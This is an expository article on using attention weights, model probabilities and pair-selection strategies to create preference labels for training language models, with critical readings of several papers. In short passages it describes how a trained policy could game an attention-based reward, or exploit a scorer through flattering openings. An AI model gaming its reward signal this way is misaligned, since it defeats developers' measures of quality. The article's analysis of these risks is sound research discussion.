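A language model represents each token as a vector, which is a list of numbers, and updates these vectors in a series of layers. In each layer, an attention step passes information from earlier tokens to later ones. The model calculates three new vectors from each token's vector: a query, a key and a value. The attention weight that token $t$ gives to token $j$ depends on how well the query $q_t$ matches the key $k_j$:

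$$a_{tj}=\frac{e^{\,q_t\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_{i\le t}e^{\,q_t\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d}}}$$

The product $q_t\cdot k_j$ is large when the two vectors point in similar directions. Each vector has $d$ entries. The sum runs over token $t$ and every token before it, so the weights add up to 1. The attention step then uses these weights to average the tokens' value vectors.

Suppose the policy is about to write the number in an answer about eggs, and consider only three tokens from the prompt. After the division by $\sqrt{d}$, the matching scores are 1 for "egg", 2 for "soft" and 0 for "yolk". The exponentials are 2.72, 7.39 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the weights in the average are 0.24 for "egg", 0.67 for "soft" and 0.09 for "yolk".

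Each layer runs several attention steps, called heads, in parallel, and each head produces its own set of weights. Meta's Llama-3-8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so every new token comes with 1,024 sets of weights. Anyone who wants a single number has to choose among them or average them.

The attention ratio is the attention on the relevant part of the input divided by the total attention counted. The ratio depends heavily on what the total includes. Suppose a model gives 10 percent of its attention to the right photograph, 5 percent to a wrong one and 85 percent to text. The ratio for the right photograph is 0.67 if the total includes only the photographs and 0.10 if it includes everything.

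Human gaze is evidence about the rater, unlike attention weights, which are evidence about the model. An eye tracker can record which words a rater looked at before choosing between two outputs.

### What attention can reveal

The model computes attention weights whenever it produces output, so using them requires no rater, judge or payment to another company. They also don't depend on another model's biases about length or formatting. However, the developer needs access to the model's internals, which rules out most commercial models.

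Storing the attention weights can take a lot of memory. A model the size of Llama-3-8B computes more than 200 million of them when it writes a 200-token answer to a 1,000-token prompt. But a developer who needs only a ratio can add up the relevant weights as the model writes and store one number per token.

Attention can also reveal when a model has described a photograph by guessing what such photographs usually contain, which is hard to tell from a fluent description. In *LOOKBACK*, Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026) showed that a model's confidence is a poor guide to whether it has guessed. They had two vision-language models, which take images as well as text, write 25 answers to each of 1,000 prompts from two benchmarks. They then ranked each prompt's answers by Self-Certainty, a standard measure of confidence, once with the image and once without it. The same answer ranked first both times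 in 36 to 64 percent of cases, compared with the 4 percent expected by chance.

The models' attention to the image was above average when they wrote nouns, adjectives and numbers, which tend to describe what is in a picture, and below average when they wrote words such as "the" and "is". Confidence showed the opposite pattern, because grammatical words are easy to predict. Attention therefore seems to carry some information about how the models use the image that confidence lacks.

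However, someone must know in advance which part of the input is relevant. This is easy to know when a question names one of several images or asks for a summary of an attached document. In the egg prompt, every word is relevant, and a model could attend closely to "soft yolk" while writing either the six-minute answer or the twelve-minute one.

### MIA-DPO: attention as a filter

*MIA-DPO* (Liu, Zang and colleagues, 2024) used attention to build training pairs for models that confuse one image with another. Some mistakes come from losing track of the order of the images. In one example, a model was asked about the third image, which showed birds in the sky, but described the train in the fourth. Others come from mixing up details. When asked for the color of a car, a model gave the color of a motorcycle in the next picture.

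The researchers began with an existing set of questions, each about a single image and with a known answer. They made each question harder by adding unrelated images. Some prompts contained a sequence of two to five images, some a grid of two to nine, and some a small image pasted onto the middle of a larger one. Each question specified which image it was about, so the known answer stayed correct.

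The policy then generated answers to these questions. For each answer $y$, the researchers computed

$$R(y)=\frac{A_{\text{target}}}{A_{\text{sum}}}$$

where $A_{\text{target}}$ is the attention on the image in question and $A_{\text{sum}}$ is the attention on all the images. If the ratio was at or below a threshold, the answer became the rejected side of a pair. The known answer became the chosen side.

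The threshold for sequences was 0.7 with two images, 0.6 with three and 0.5 with four or five. The researchers set these values after looking at how the ratios were distributed. The thresholds are fairly strict, since a model that spread its attention evenly would have a ratio of 0.5 with two images and 0.2 with five. With two images, an answer would be rejected even if the model gave the right image twice as much attention as the wrong one.

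Three more filters removed about 5 percent of the pairs. They dropped answers in which the model had little confidence, pairs whose answers differed greatly in length, and pairs whose answers were almost identical, such as "apple" and "apples". About 29,000 pairs remained for LLaVA-v1.5 and 23,000 for the newer InternLM-XC2.5. The researchers then trained each model with DPO plus a small term that raises the probability of the chosen answer.

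In this procedure, the existing dataset supplies the preferred answer, and attention only determines which of the policy's answers becomes the rejected one. The attention rule never ranks two sampled outputs or checks that a rejected answer is wrong. If the policy correctly wrote "The car in the second picture is white" with its attention spread too widely, and the known answer was "White", the pair could teach the policy to avoid a correct answer.

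### Did attention make the difference?

Training raised LLaVA-v1.5's average on five multi-image benchmarks from 40.4 to 43.4. Without the three extra filters, the average reached 42.3. InternLM-XC2.5 improved from 53.6 to 57.9 on the same benchmarks, but its average on seven single-image benchmarks fell from 74.2 to 73.5. LLaVA-v1.5's single-image average hardly changed.

About half of InternLM-XC2.5's gain comes from one benchmark, Mantis, where its score rose by 11 points. Its scores on the other four benchmarks rose by 0.8 to 4.5 points. Mantis has 217 questions, so each Mantis score has a margin of error of nearly 7 points.

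Liu and colleagues also compared their model with versions of LLaVA-v1.5 trained by three earlier preference methods, none of which improved on the original model's average score. Because those methods used single-image data, the comparison shows that training on multi-image data helps on multi-image tests, but it does not show how much the attention rule contributed.

Measuring that contribution would require training on the same questions and the same number of pairs, but with rejected answers picked at random. The main ablation tests, which remove or replace one part of the method at a time, cover the extra filters and the three layouts but don't include this comparison. In a test reported in the appendix, GPT-4o-mini replaced the attention rule as the judge. It scored each of the policy's answers out of 10 against the known answer, and answers scoring below 7 became the rejected side.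 The resulting model averaged 42.7, compared with 43.4 with the attention rule.

This is the best evidence for the method, because the judge could see the correct answer and attention still did at least as well. The 0.7-point difference is too small to show that attention is better, since stopping the training after two passes through the data instead of three changed the average by 0.9 points. Random selection wasn't tested here either. Because the chosen answer was always correct, any sensible choice of rejected answers might have produced much of the gain.

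### LookBack: scoring several outputs

Cho and colleagues' method comes closer to producing a preference label, because it gives every sampled output a score. For each token $t$ in an output, let $p_t$ be the probability that the model gave to that token and $A_t$ the share of its attention that fell on the image, averaged over all layers and heads. The token's score is

$$u_t=\log p_t+\alpha\log A_t$$

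where $\alpha$ sets how much attention counts. A token scores well if the model was confident and was also drawing on the image. The output's score is an average of these, in which tokens with more attention on the image count for more:

$$S=\sum_t q_t\,u_t,\qquad q_t=\frac{A_t^{\lambda}}{\sum_j A_j^{\lambda}}$$

A larger $\lambda$ concentrates the average on the tokens with the most attention to the image.

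Suppose one output is "a car", another is "a truck", and $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ are both 1. In both outputs, "a" has a probability of 0.9 and an image share of 0.1. "Car" has a probability of 0.5 and an image share of 0.3, while "truck" has 0.6 and 0.1. "A truck" wins on confidence alone, but "a car" wins under LookBack, with a score of −2.02 against −2.61.

Cho and colleagues tested the method by sampling 5 or 25 answers to each question and picking the one with the highest score. The table gives averages over four benchmarks and both sample sizes. The last column, averaged here from their results, shows what a perfect selector would have achieved with the same answers:

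| Model | Random choice | Self-Certainty | LookBack | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 60.2 | 62.4 | 63.7 | 85.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 67.0 | 67.8 | 69.9 | 87.8 |
| InternVL3-8B | 69.0 | 70.8 | 72.3 | 89.5 |

Of the methods tested, LookBack had the best average on all three models. But it captured only 14 to 16 percent of the improvement a perfect selector would have made over random choice. On one benchmark, HallusionBench, it did no better than random choice with InternVL3-8B.

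A control experiment supports the claim that LookBack's score depends on the image. The researchers kept LLaVA's answers fixed but swapped in an unrelated image when scoring them. The swap removed 90 percent of LookBack's advantage over random choice on one benchmark and all of it on another. Self-Certainty lost about half of its advantage on one benchmark and none on the other.

Six people also judged which description was more accurate in each of 50 pairs of image descriptions where LookBack and Self-Certainty had made different choices. They preferred LookBack's choice in 50 percent of judgments and Self-Certainty's in 35 percent, and called the rest ties. LookBack's choice got more votes in 27 pairs and Self-Certainty's in 14. A split at least that uneven would occur about 6 percent of the time if neither method were better, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive.

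A developer could turn these scores into preference labels by marking the higher-scoring output as chosen. Cho and colleagues didn't train a model this way or report how often the better of two random outputs got the higher score. The modest gains with 25 candidates suggest that labels on hard pairs would contain many errors.

### The same idea in text

A similar ratio is possible without images, because a summary should draw on the document it summarises. *Lookback Lens* (Chuang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) compares the attention each head gives to the supplied text with the attention it gives to the words the model has already written. A simple classifier uses these ratios to predict whether a passage contains claims the text doesn't support. The classifier has to learn from labelled examples which heads are informative, so the method reduces the need for labels but doesn't remove it.

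An attention ratio is hard to apply to mathematics problems because they have no obvious irrelevant part. Han, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *From Rewarding What Models Say to How They Think*, instead trained a small reward model to recognise good patterns of attention. Its inputs are the policy's attention weights and hidden states (the token vectors in the final layer). Each training pair contained a correct and an incorrect solution to the same problem, as determined by an answer checker. The reward model ranked the correct solution higher in 78.6 percent of pairs with a 1.7-billion-parameter policy and 85.3 percent with a 4-billion-parameter policy.

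To check whether attention mattered, the researchers shuffled the attention weights and left the hidden states unchanged. Accuracy with the smaller policy fell to 62.5 percent. But they had also trained the reward model to give lower scores to shuffled attention, so accuracy was likely to fall whatever the weights contained.

A version trained without that part ranked 76.4 percent of pairs correctly with the real attention weights and 76.2 percent with shuffled ones, so it barely used attention. It was still only about 2 points less accurate than the full version, so most of the useful information seems to have been in the hidden states.

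### Weighting words in pairs that already have labels

Other methods start with an existing preference label and use attention for credit assignment, which means working out which words made an output good or bad. DPO treats every token alike. If the twelve-minute egg answer loses to the six-minute one, the error is the word "twelve", but training also lowers the relative probability of the harmless words around it.

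*Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents AttentionPO, a method that starts with labelled pairs and uses attention to give some tokens more influence. For one model, the labels came from GPT-4's grades of outputs by various models. For the other, a reward model scored five samples from the policy, and the highest- and lowest-scoring samples formed the pair.

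Before training, the policy judges each pair of outputs by answering "A" or "B". The researchers take the final layer's attention from that one-token answer to every token in the two outputs, average it over the heads, and repeat with the outputs in the opposite order. They then average the two results and scale the weights to add up to 1 within each output. They ignore the answer itself and keep the original label even if the policy chose the other output.

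The weights then enter the reward that DPO assigns to an output. Write $\rho_t$ for the policy's probability of token $t$ divided by the reference model's, $|y|$ for the number of tokens and $w_t$ for the token's weight. Leaving out the constant that cancels, the reward is

$$r(x,y)=\beta\,|y|\sum_{t} w_t\log\rho_t$$

If every token has the same weight, $1/|y|$, this is ordinary DPO. In a ten-token answer, a token with a weight of 0.3 counts three times as much as it would under DPO, and one with a weight of 0.05 counts half as much.

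Huang and colleagues tested two versions of Llama-3-8B. Base-SFT had learned only from example answers, while Instruct is Meta's finished chat model. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard report how often a judge prefers the model's answers to those of an older GPT-4 model, and MT-Bench gives a score out of 10. GPT-4o-mini was the judge for all three:

| Benchmark | Base-SFT, DPO | Base-SFT, AttentionPO | Instruct, DPO | Instruct, AttentionPO |
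|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | 22.9 | 21.6 | 49.0 | 60.8 |
| AlpacaEval, unadjusted | 17.7 | 20.2 | 44.7 | 58.3 |
| MT-Bench | 6.54 | 6.52 | 6.73 | 7.19 |
| Arena-Hard | 38.5 | 49.7 | 54.0 | 52.1 |

AttentionPO had the best average rank of the 13 training methods compared, but it did not consistently outperform DPO. It scored 12 points higher than DPO on length-adjusted AlpacaEval with Instruct, but slightly lower with Base-SFT. On Arena-Hard, it scored 11 points higher with Base-SFT and 2 points lower with Instruct.

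Attention may not be the best source of weights either. The researchers also had Instruct divide each output into parts and rate the importance of each part from 1 to 5. The model often failed to reproduce the text accurately, so this worked on only about a sixth of the pairs. With so few pairs, they trained for five passes instead of one. The resulting model scored 61.4 on Arena-Hard, 9 points above AttentionPO, and 58.0 on length-adjusted AlpacaEval, about 3 points below AttentionPO.

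The tokens with the most weight included "True", "Neutral", "Yes" and "No". Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that attention finds the words that matter for a judgment. But because the weights in each output add up to 1, any word in a short answer gets a large share. Words that often appear as one-word answers would rank high even if attention were spread evenly.

Huang and colleagues cite Attention-Based Credit (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) as an inspiration. It uses a reward model's attention to divide an output's single score among its tokens, so reinforcement learning gets feedback throughout the output and not just at the end. Like AttentionPO, it needs another source to decide which output is better.

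### Does attention explain an output?

All of these methods assume that attention weights show what influenced the output. In 2019, Jain and Wallace challenged that assumption in *Attention is not Explanation*, finding that attention in text classifiers often matched poorly with other measures of a word's importance, and that very different weights could lead to almost the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that the existence of other possible weights doesn't make the actual ones meaningless, and that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on what the explanation is for. In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith removed weights to see whether the classifier's decision changed, and concluded that attention is a noisy guide to importance.

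Different attention weights can produce the same weighted average. If three tokens have the values 1, 2 and 3, giving all the weight to the second produces an average of 2, and so does dividing the weight equally between the first and third. Han and colleagues prove this in general for inputs that are long compared with the value vectors. In Llama-3-8B, where each head's value vectors have 128 entries, their result applies to any input of at least 130 tokens.

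Han and colleagues use the result to argue that a reward based only on text misses differences in how the model reasoned. But the result also raises a problem for rewarding attention, because an attention ratio could differ between two sets of attention weights that pass on exactly the same information. Everything the model computes from that information is the same, so the difference in weights cannot make one output better.

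Information from an image can also reach a token indirectly. In an early layer, the word "car" in a question may receive details from the photograph. A later token that attends to "car" then receives those details without attending to the photograph. This makes a low ratio weaker evidence that the model ignored the image.

Language models tend to give a lot of attention to the first few tokens regardless of their content, a pattern known as an attention sink. In Huang and colleagues' Base-SFT model, the first token of an output received 12.6 percent of the attention on that output, and the second only 3.4 percent. They reset the first token's weight to the average for its output. Without this change, Instruct did slightly worse on three of the four measures and slightly better on the fourth, length-adjusted AlpacaEval.

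A developer with a new task also can't know in advance which layer's attention to use, and needs some labelled examples to find out. Liu and colleagues found clear differences in attention between images only in the middle layers. AttentionPO worked worst with the middle layers and best with the last, while LookBack averages over all layers. These findings don't contradict one another, because the methods use attention for different purposes.

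A model can attend strongly to an image and still answer incorrectly. One question in Cho and colleagues' tests was whether the stuffed animals in a photograph were bigger than the baby. The answer with the highest LookBack score was wrong, even though it had strong attention to the image at the words for the toys, the baby and the comparison. The researchers conclude that attention is more useful for questions about what is in an image than for questions about how the things in it compare. For preference labels, a low ratio may therefore justify suspicion of an output, but a high one is weak evidence of quality.

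Attention may also help developers find unreliable labels. Zang (2025), in *Alleviating Attention Hacking in Discriminative Reward Modeling through Interaction Distillation*, examined a reward model trained on Anthropic's data about helpful and harmless replies. The model's attention built up steadily over the prompt and output when it ranked a pair correctly, but tended to jump near the end when it ranked a pair wrongly. Zang attributes the errors to this late focus, though pairs that are hard to judge could also produce the pattern. A developer could still send pairs with late jumps to a human rater if the pattern holds for other reward models.

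### Rewarding attention directly

A developer can also train the policy to produce the desired attention. Lilienthal, Mukherjee and Horawalavithana (2026), in *Reward Design for Physical Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, tried this on physics problems with diagrams. Their attention reward was higher when more of the model's attention fell on non-white parts of the picture, since white areas are usually empty background. They used reinforcement learning to train two models, Gemma 4 E2B and Molmo2-O-7B. In some runs they combined the attention reward only with a reward for correct formatting, and in others they combined it with a reward for correct answers.

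| Rewards used in training | Gemma 4 | Molmo 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Format | 7.1% | 4.5% |
| Format and attention | 5.3% | 4.5% |
| Format and correct answers | 18.3% | 8.5% |
| Format, correct answers and attention | 17.1% | 9.7% |

Without a reward for correct answers, the attention reward did not improve either model's accuracy on 1,000 test problems. When training also rewarded correct answers, Molmo 2 gained 1.2 points and Gemma 4 lost 1.2, both within the normal variation between training runs.

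Lilienthal and colleagues then tested whether it mattered which part of the picture Molmo 2 attended to. They replaced the non-white area with randomly chosen areas of the picture and repeated the training. Average accuracy over three benchmarks was between 11.4 and 12.1 percent with the random areas, compared with 11.5 percent with the non-white area. If the attention reward helped at all, it wasn't by directing the model's attention to the meaningful parts of the diagram.

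Adding random noise to the attention measurements reduced accuracy to between 4.8 and 6.6 percent, below the 10.7 percent the model scored with no attention reward. The test therefore mainly shows that an erratic reward lowers accuracy, although the researchers infer from it that the reward has to reflect the model's actual attention.

Training on attention can also make it a worse signal. Before training, answers may tend to be better when a larger share of attention is on the image. Once training rewards that share, the policy can learn to raise it without using the image any better, much as a policy can learn to write longer answers for a judge that scores them higher. Because different attention weights can pass on the same information, the policy may be able to do this without changing its answers.

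Attention patterns also shift as the policy learns, so Han and colleagues periodically retrain their reward model on solutions from the latest policy, which requires an answer checker each time. In their tests, adding the attention-based reward to existing reinforcement learning methods raised the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts by an average of 2.9 percentage points. The average accuracy of single attempts rose less, and with the 4-billion-parameter policy and one common method, it rose by only 0.2 points. Some of the larger gains come from only a few problems. For example, an increase from 20.0 to 26.7 percent on AIME 2025 means that the policy solved two more of its 30 problems.

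MIA-DPO is less exposed to this risk. Liu and colleagues used attention to select the pairs and then trained only on the text, so training did not directly reward the policy for changing its attention.

### Labels from the model's own probabilities

A model's output probabilities are another internal signal that requires no outside judge. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Spread Preference Annotation*, first train a policy with DPO on a small set of human labels, then use the policy to label new pairs of its own outputs. The label comes from the reward implied by DPO:

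$$P(A\succ B)=\sigma\Big(\beta\big[\log\rho(x,A)-\log\rho(x,B)\big]\Big)$$

As before, $\rho$ is the policy's probability of an output divided by the reference model's. If the first round of training doubled the probability of one output and halved that of another, and $\beta$ is 0.1, the first output has a 53 percent chance of being labeled the preferred one. This calculation uses the probabilities of whole outputs, whereas a model judge's soft label uses only the probabilities of its answer token.

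This method can rank any two outputs, and nobody has to specify which part of the prompt is relevant. But the human labels determine what the policy learns to prefer, and later rounds can repeat and strengthen its mistakes. Kim and colleagues try to limit this by giving less weight to labels that are likely to be wrong. They report strong results with human labels for only about 3 percent of a standard dataset. Their approach would suit the egg prompt better than attention. Even if both outputs drew on the same words of the prompt, the policy could apply what it had learned from labelled answers to other questions.

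## The case for choosing or constructing pairs that differ clearly

If most labelling errors come from close pairs, choosing pairs that differ more clearly can help more than using a better labeller. If $s$, the standard deviation of output quality, is 0.5, halving a labeller's noise raises the share of correct labels on random pairs from 63 to 73 percent. Leaving the noise unchanged but showing the labeller only the best and worst of every eight outputs would raise the share to about 80 percent.

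Clear pairs are hard to find without already knowing which outputs are good. Developers can prompt a model to write one good output and one bad one, score many outputs and keep the best and worst, or use an outside check such as a software test. Some of these methods also supply the label, so nobody has to compare the outputs.

### Opposed prompts

In *RLCD*, Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) had a model write each pair from two versions of the same prompt, one describing the coming reply as harmless and the other as harmful. The output from the first version automatically becomes the chosen one. For the egg question, a prompt for a helpful reply might produce the six-minute answer, while a prompt for an unhelpful one might produce "Just guess."

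The two versions should otherwise be worded almost identically, so that the outputs differ on little besides the criterion. The researchers placed a short description in parentheses just before the assistant's turn. They wrote 16 pairs of descriptions for harmlessness, one for helpfulness and three for story outlines.

The argument against random pairs is that both outputs often do equally well or badly on the criterion, so labeling errors can overwhelm the useful labels. In one conversation, a user wanted to make a damaging claim about someone, and both random outputs offered help. LLaMA-7B, acting as the judge, gave one of them a 57.7 percent chance of being better. It was even closer to undecided on about 60 percent of pairs. When the outputs were generated from opposed prompts, one called the claim a bad idea and the other encouraged it.

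The accuracy of a constructed label depends on how strongly the prompts affect the outputs. If quality is normally distributed with standard deviation $s$ under both prompts, and the averages differ by $\delta$, the label is right with probability

$$P(\text{correct})=\Phi\left(\frac{\delta}{s\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. That is 76 percent when $\delta$ equals $s$, 92 percent at $2s$ and 98 percent at $3s$. No labeller is involved, so a labeller's noise can't reduce it. But if the model ignores the descriptions, $\delta$ is 0 and the labels are coin tosses.

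### Constructed labels against a model judge

Yang and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B in two ways. One used constructed pairs, and the other used random pairs labelled by a model judge. They also tried a third set, for which the judge relabelled the constructed pairs. Either LLaMA-7B or LLaMA-30B wrote the outputs and acted as the judge. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred the policy trained on constructed pairs and labels:

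| Task | Against judged random pairs, 7B | Against judged random pairs, 30B | Against judged constructed pairs, 7B | Against judged constructed pairs, 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 84.8 | 60.3 | 86.0 | 54.6 |
| Helpfulness | 85.4 | 47.8 | 86.3 | 47.3 |
| Story outlines | 78.5 | 35.9 | 88.8 | 36.4 |

With the 7B model, constructed labels did much better than the judge's. Their lead was at least as large when the judge labelled the same constructed pairs, so the smaller judge seems to have gained little from seeing clearer pairs. The advantage came mainly from not using that judge's labels, which weakens the claim that close pairs are the main problem, at least for a very poor judge.

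With the 30B model, the advantage mostly disappeared. Human evaluators still rated the policy trained on constructed labels as equal or slightly better on every task, although GPT-4 preferred the other policy's story outlines. The judge was much weaker than those in use today. Both LLaMA models were base models, not trained to follow instructions, and the judge received no solved examples.

Yang and colleagues also measured how often the resulting reward models agreed with people on 2,000 pairs. On harmlessness, agreement was 52.4 percent with constructed labels from the 7B model and 35.6 percent with the judge's labels. With the 30B model, the figures were 55.9 and 45.7 percent. On helpfulness, the difference was smaller, at 64.4 versus 60.6 percent with the 7B model and 66.7 versus 66.2 percent with the 30B model.

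These figures measure label accuracy only indirectly, because they describe what the reward models learned. Even so, 52.4 percent is barely better than guessing. Either many constructed labels were wrong, or the contrast between "harmless" and "harmful" prompts differed from the distinctions people made.

Lin and colleagues tested this more directly by having GPT-4o compare ordinary outputs with outputs prompted to be good or bad. GPT-4o contradicted the intended order in 11 to 15 percent of comparisons when Gemma-2B wrote the outputs, 4 to 9 percent with Llama-3-8B, and 1 to 3 percent with Qwen2.5-32B. It rated other comparisons as ties, up to 14 percent with Gemma. Constructing pairs this way therefore works best with a model that follows instructions well, which is also the kind of model that makes a good judge. Pairing a good-prompted output with a bad-prompted one should produce fewer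 failures, since both prompts widen the gap.

### From constructed to random pairs

Lin and colleagues' method, Curriculum-RLAIF, uses both kinds of pair and trains the reward model on the easy ones first. The first quarter of the training data contains constructed pairs. The second quarter matches ordinary outputs with ones prompted to be bad, and the third matches ordinary outputs with ones prompted to be good. The last quarter contains random pairs labelled by Llama-3.3-70B, so only this stage needs a judge.

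The researchers then used each reward model to train a policy, and GPT-4o compared the policy's outputs with those of the original model. These are the win rates for Llama-3-8B:

| Pairs used to train the reward model | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constructed pairs only | 85% | 88% | 81% |
| Random pairs only | 88% | 90% | 85% |
| All four stages, easiest first | 93% | 95% | 92% |
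| All four stages, shuffled | 86% | 87% | 85% |
| All four stages, hardest first | 80% | 82% | 81% |

Random pairs labeled by a capable judge did slightly better than constructed pairs alone, the reverse of the earlier result with LLaMA-7B. Combining the two kinds helped only when training used them in the right order. On harmlessness and helpfulness, starting with the hardest pairs did worse than using either kind alone, even though the data were the same as in the best run.

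Part of the benefit therefore comes from the order. Sorting only random pairs by the reward model's estimate of the gap gave win rates of 89, 91 and 90 percent. Sorting the mixed data the same way gave 91, 93 and 95 percent, so the fixed four-stage order isn't essential. The fixed order's main advantage is that it needs no gap estimates.

The gains were smaller for Qwen2.5-32B, whose win rates rose from 90–93 percent with random pairs to 95–97 percent. Scores this close to 100 leave little room to distinguish methods. Mixing all the pairs together would also be a better comparison with ordinary training than shuffling the stages.

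### The best and worst of several outputs

Developers can also widen the gap by pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring of $n$ outputs. For normally distributed quality and a perfect scorer, the expected gap is:

| Outputs sampled | 2 | 5 | 8 | 20 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected gap | 1.13 $s$ | 2.33 $s$ | 2.85 $s$ | 3.73 $s$ | 5.9 $s$ |

Going from two outputs, which are a random pair, to eight multiplies the expected gap by 2.5, but going from eight to 400 only doubles it. The LLM-jp-4 team sampled four outputs, which gives an expected gap of 2.06 $s$.

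A real scorer makes errors, and the highest and lowest scores are where those errors are likely to be largest. Suppose each score is the true quality plus a random error with standard deviation $\tau$. Write $d_n$ for the multiplier in the table and $\rho$ for the correlation between score and quality. Then

$$\rho=\frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2+\tau^2}},\qquad \text{expected score gap}=\frac{d_n s}{\rho},\qquad \text{expected true gap}=\rho\,d_n s$$

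If the errors vary as much as quality does, $\rho$ is 0.71. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of eight outputs then appear to be 4.0 $s$ apart but are really 2.0 $s$ apart. The scorer would still put the better of these two first about 96 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent if there were only two outputs to begin with.

Rare, large errors are more harmful because a larger sample is more likely to include one. Suppose one output in a hundred has some feature, such as a flattering opening, that makes the scorer rank it above everything else. Such an output is chosen about 5 percent of the time with five samples and about 98 percent of the time with 400.

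### How far apart the outputs should be

*Finding the Sweet Spot* found that sampling more outputs per prompt can make the trained policy worse. The researchers sampled outputs from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, scored them with a reward model and used the highest- and lowest-scoring outputs as preference pairs for DPO. The policy's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval was 45.2 percent with five samples per prompt, 46.9 with 20, 43.0 with 60 and 42.0 with 400.

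They then kept the highest-scoring of 400 outputs as the chosen one and varied the rejected one:

| Position of the rejected output | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Lowest score of all | 42.0% |
| 2 standard deviations below the mean | 49.1% |
| 1 standard deviation below | 48.3% |
| At the mean | 48.2% |
| 1 standard deviation above | 42.3% |
| 2 standard deviations above | 28.4% |

The paper recommends a rejected output 2 standard deviations below the mean. In tests of all 21 pairings on four models, with 200 samples per prompt, pairing it with a chosen output 2 standard deviations above the mean usually worked best. But AlpacaEval has only 805 questions, so differences of about a point are weak evidence. The results in the table support rejecting neither the very worst outputs nor those nearly as good as the chosen one, but they don't show which of the three positions in between is best.

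With fewer samples, the paper suggests rejecting the lowest-scoring of five random outputs and choosing the highest-scoring of all $n$. The lowest of five draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, so this rule is closer to rejecting an output 1 standard deviation below the mean than one 2 below. Under this rule, the policies generally improved as $n$ rose from 5 to 200, though Llama-3-8B-Instruct got slightly worse after 100.

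The researchers attribute the failure of the extreme pairs to overfitting. Those pairs produced the lowest training loss but not the best policy. Once DPO has separated two outputs widely, the loss is close to zero and the pair contributes little more to training. Scoring errors could also be responsible, or the worst of 400 outputs could be too unusual to be useful. An answer that breaks off after three words is easy to reject, but if the policy writes one only once in 400 attempts, learning to avoid it improves the policy very little.

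### Selecting pairs without a scorer

Diwan, Ergen and colleagues (2025), in *Clear Preferences Leave Traces*, proposed a filter that needs no judge or reward model. It uses the probabilities that the reference model gives to the two outputs, and keeps a pair if

$$\left|\frac{\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{|y_w|}-\frac{\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}{|y_l|}\right|\ge\delta$$

Here $\delta$ is the filter's threshold. Dividing by the number of tokens, $|y|$, stops long outputs from looking improbable merely because they are long. A difference of 1 means the typical token in one output was 2.7 times as probable as the typical token in the other.

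The filter uses only the size of the probability difference, so the reference model doesn't have to favor the better output, and a developer could apply the filter before collecting any labels. On UltraFeedback, pairs with larger probability differences also had larger differences in their GPT-4 scores.

The filter improved training a little. One Llama model scored 7.40 on MT-Bench after training on all the pairs and 7.80 after training on the 31 percent with a difference of at least 2. Another rose from 7.74 to 7.88 with 57 percent of the pairs. Mistral 7B rose from 6.96 to 7.13 with 70 percent, but barely improved with 48 or 21 percent. The best threshold varied between models, and the smaller changes could easily be noise in the benchmark.

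UltraFeedback's outputs come from many different models, so a large difference in probability between two outputs may partly reflect how different the two models are. Two samples from one policy tend to have more similar average probabilities, so the filter might discard most random pairs, or keep those in which one output is merely worded oddly.

PILAF changes how the policy generates the pair. Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *PILAF*, sample both outputs normally half the time. Otherwise, they sample one from a version of the policy that exaggerates what training has changed so far, and the other from a version that partly undoes it. If $h_\theta$ and $h_{\text{ref}}$ are the scores that the policy and the reference model give to each possible next token, the two versions use

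$$h^+=(1+\beta)h_\theta-\beta h_{\text{ref}},\qquad h^-=(1-\beta)h_\theta+\beta h_{\text{ref}}$$

If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training has raised a token's score from 1 to 2, the two versions give it 2.1 and 1.9, which is a small change. If the reward implied by the policy matched true quality and had an $s$ of 0.5, outputs from the first version would be only 0.5 better on average. A labeller still has to compare the two versions' outputs.

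The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on prompts from Anthropic's data, using a reward model in place of human labellers. In one setup, the final reward was −9.80 with PILAF, −10.16 with random pairs, and −10.13 with pairs made from the best and worst of eight responses, as ranked by the policy's own implied reward. Only the differences between these rewards matter. PILAF also kept the policy closer to the reference model than either alternative did, and it reached their final rewards with about 40 percent less training. It needed 1.5 times as much computation per pair as random sampling, while the best-and-worst method needed 4 times as much.

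The same reward model supplied the labels and measured the results, so these tests show only that PILAF learned that model's preferences efficiently. The method might perform differently with people, whose errors may not follow the Bradley-Terry model.

### What clear pairs can leave out

Training on clear pairs may teach a policy surface cues without teaching it the distinctions it still needs to learn. A policy that already gives sensible answers about eggs learns nothing useful from seeing "Just guess" rejected. It may still need to learn whether to mention the size of the egg, and few obviously bad answers would help it learn that.

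Surface cues are a particular risk with opposed prompts. If a model writes shorter replies when asked to be unhelpful, every label also rewards length. Yang and colleagues' example of a good result is consistent with this. When asked what Thomas Edison invented, the policy trained on constructed pairs wrote a long paragraph that mentioned the light bulb several times, while a competing policy wrote only "The light bulb." They present the longer answer as clearly better, but a reader who wanted a quick answer might prefer the shorter one.

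Feng and colleagues provide a mathematical version of the objection. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the information that one label adds about the reward model's parameters is proportional to

$$\sigma(g)\,\big[1-\sigma(g)\big]\,v^2$$

where $g$ is the quality gap and $v$ measures how differently the parameters affect the two outputs' scores. The first part is largest when the outputs are equally good, because the label is then hardest to predict. It falls from 0.25 at a gap of 0 to 0.05 at a gap of 3. So a close pair is the more informative one if $v$ is the same for both.

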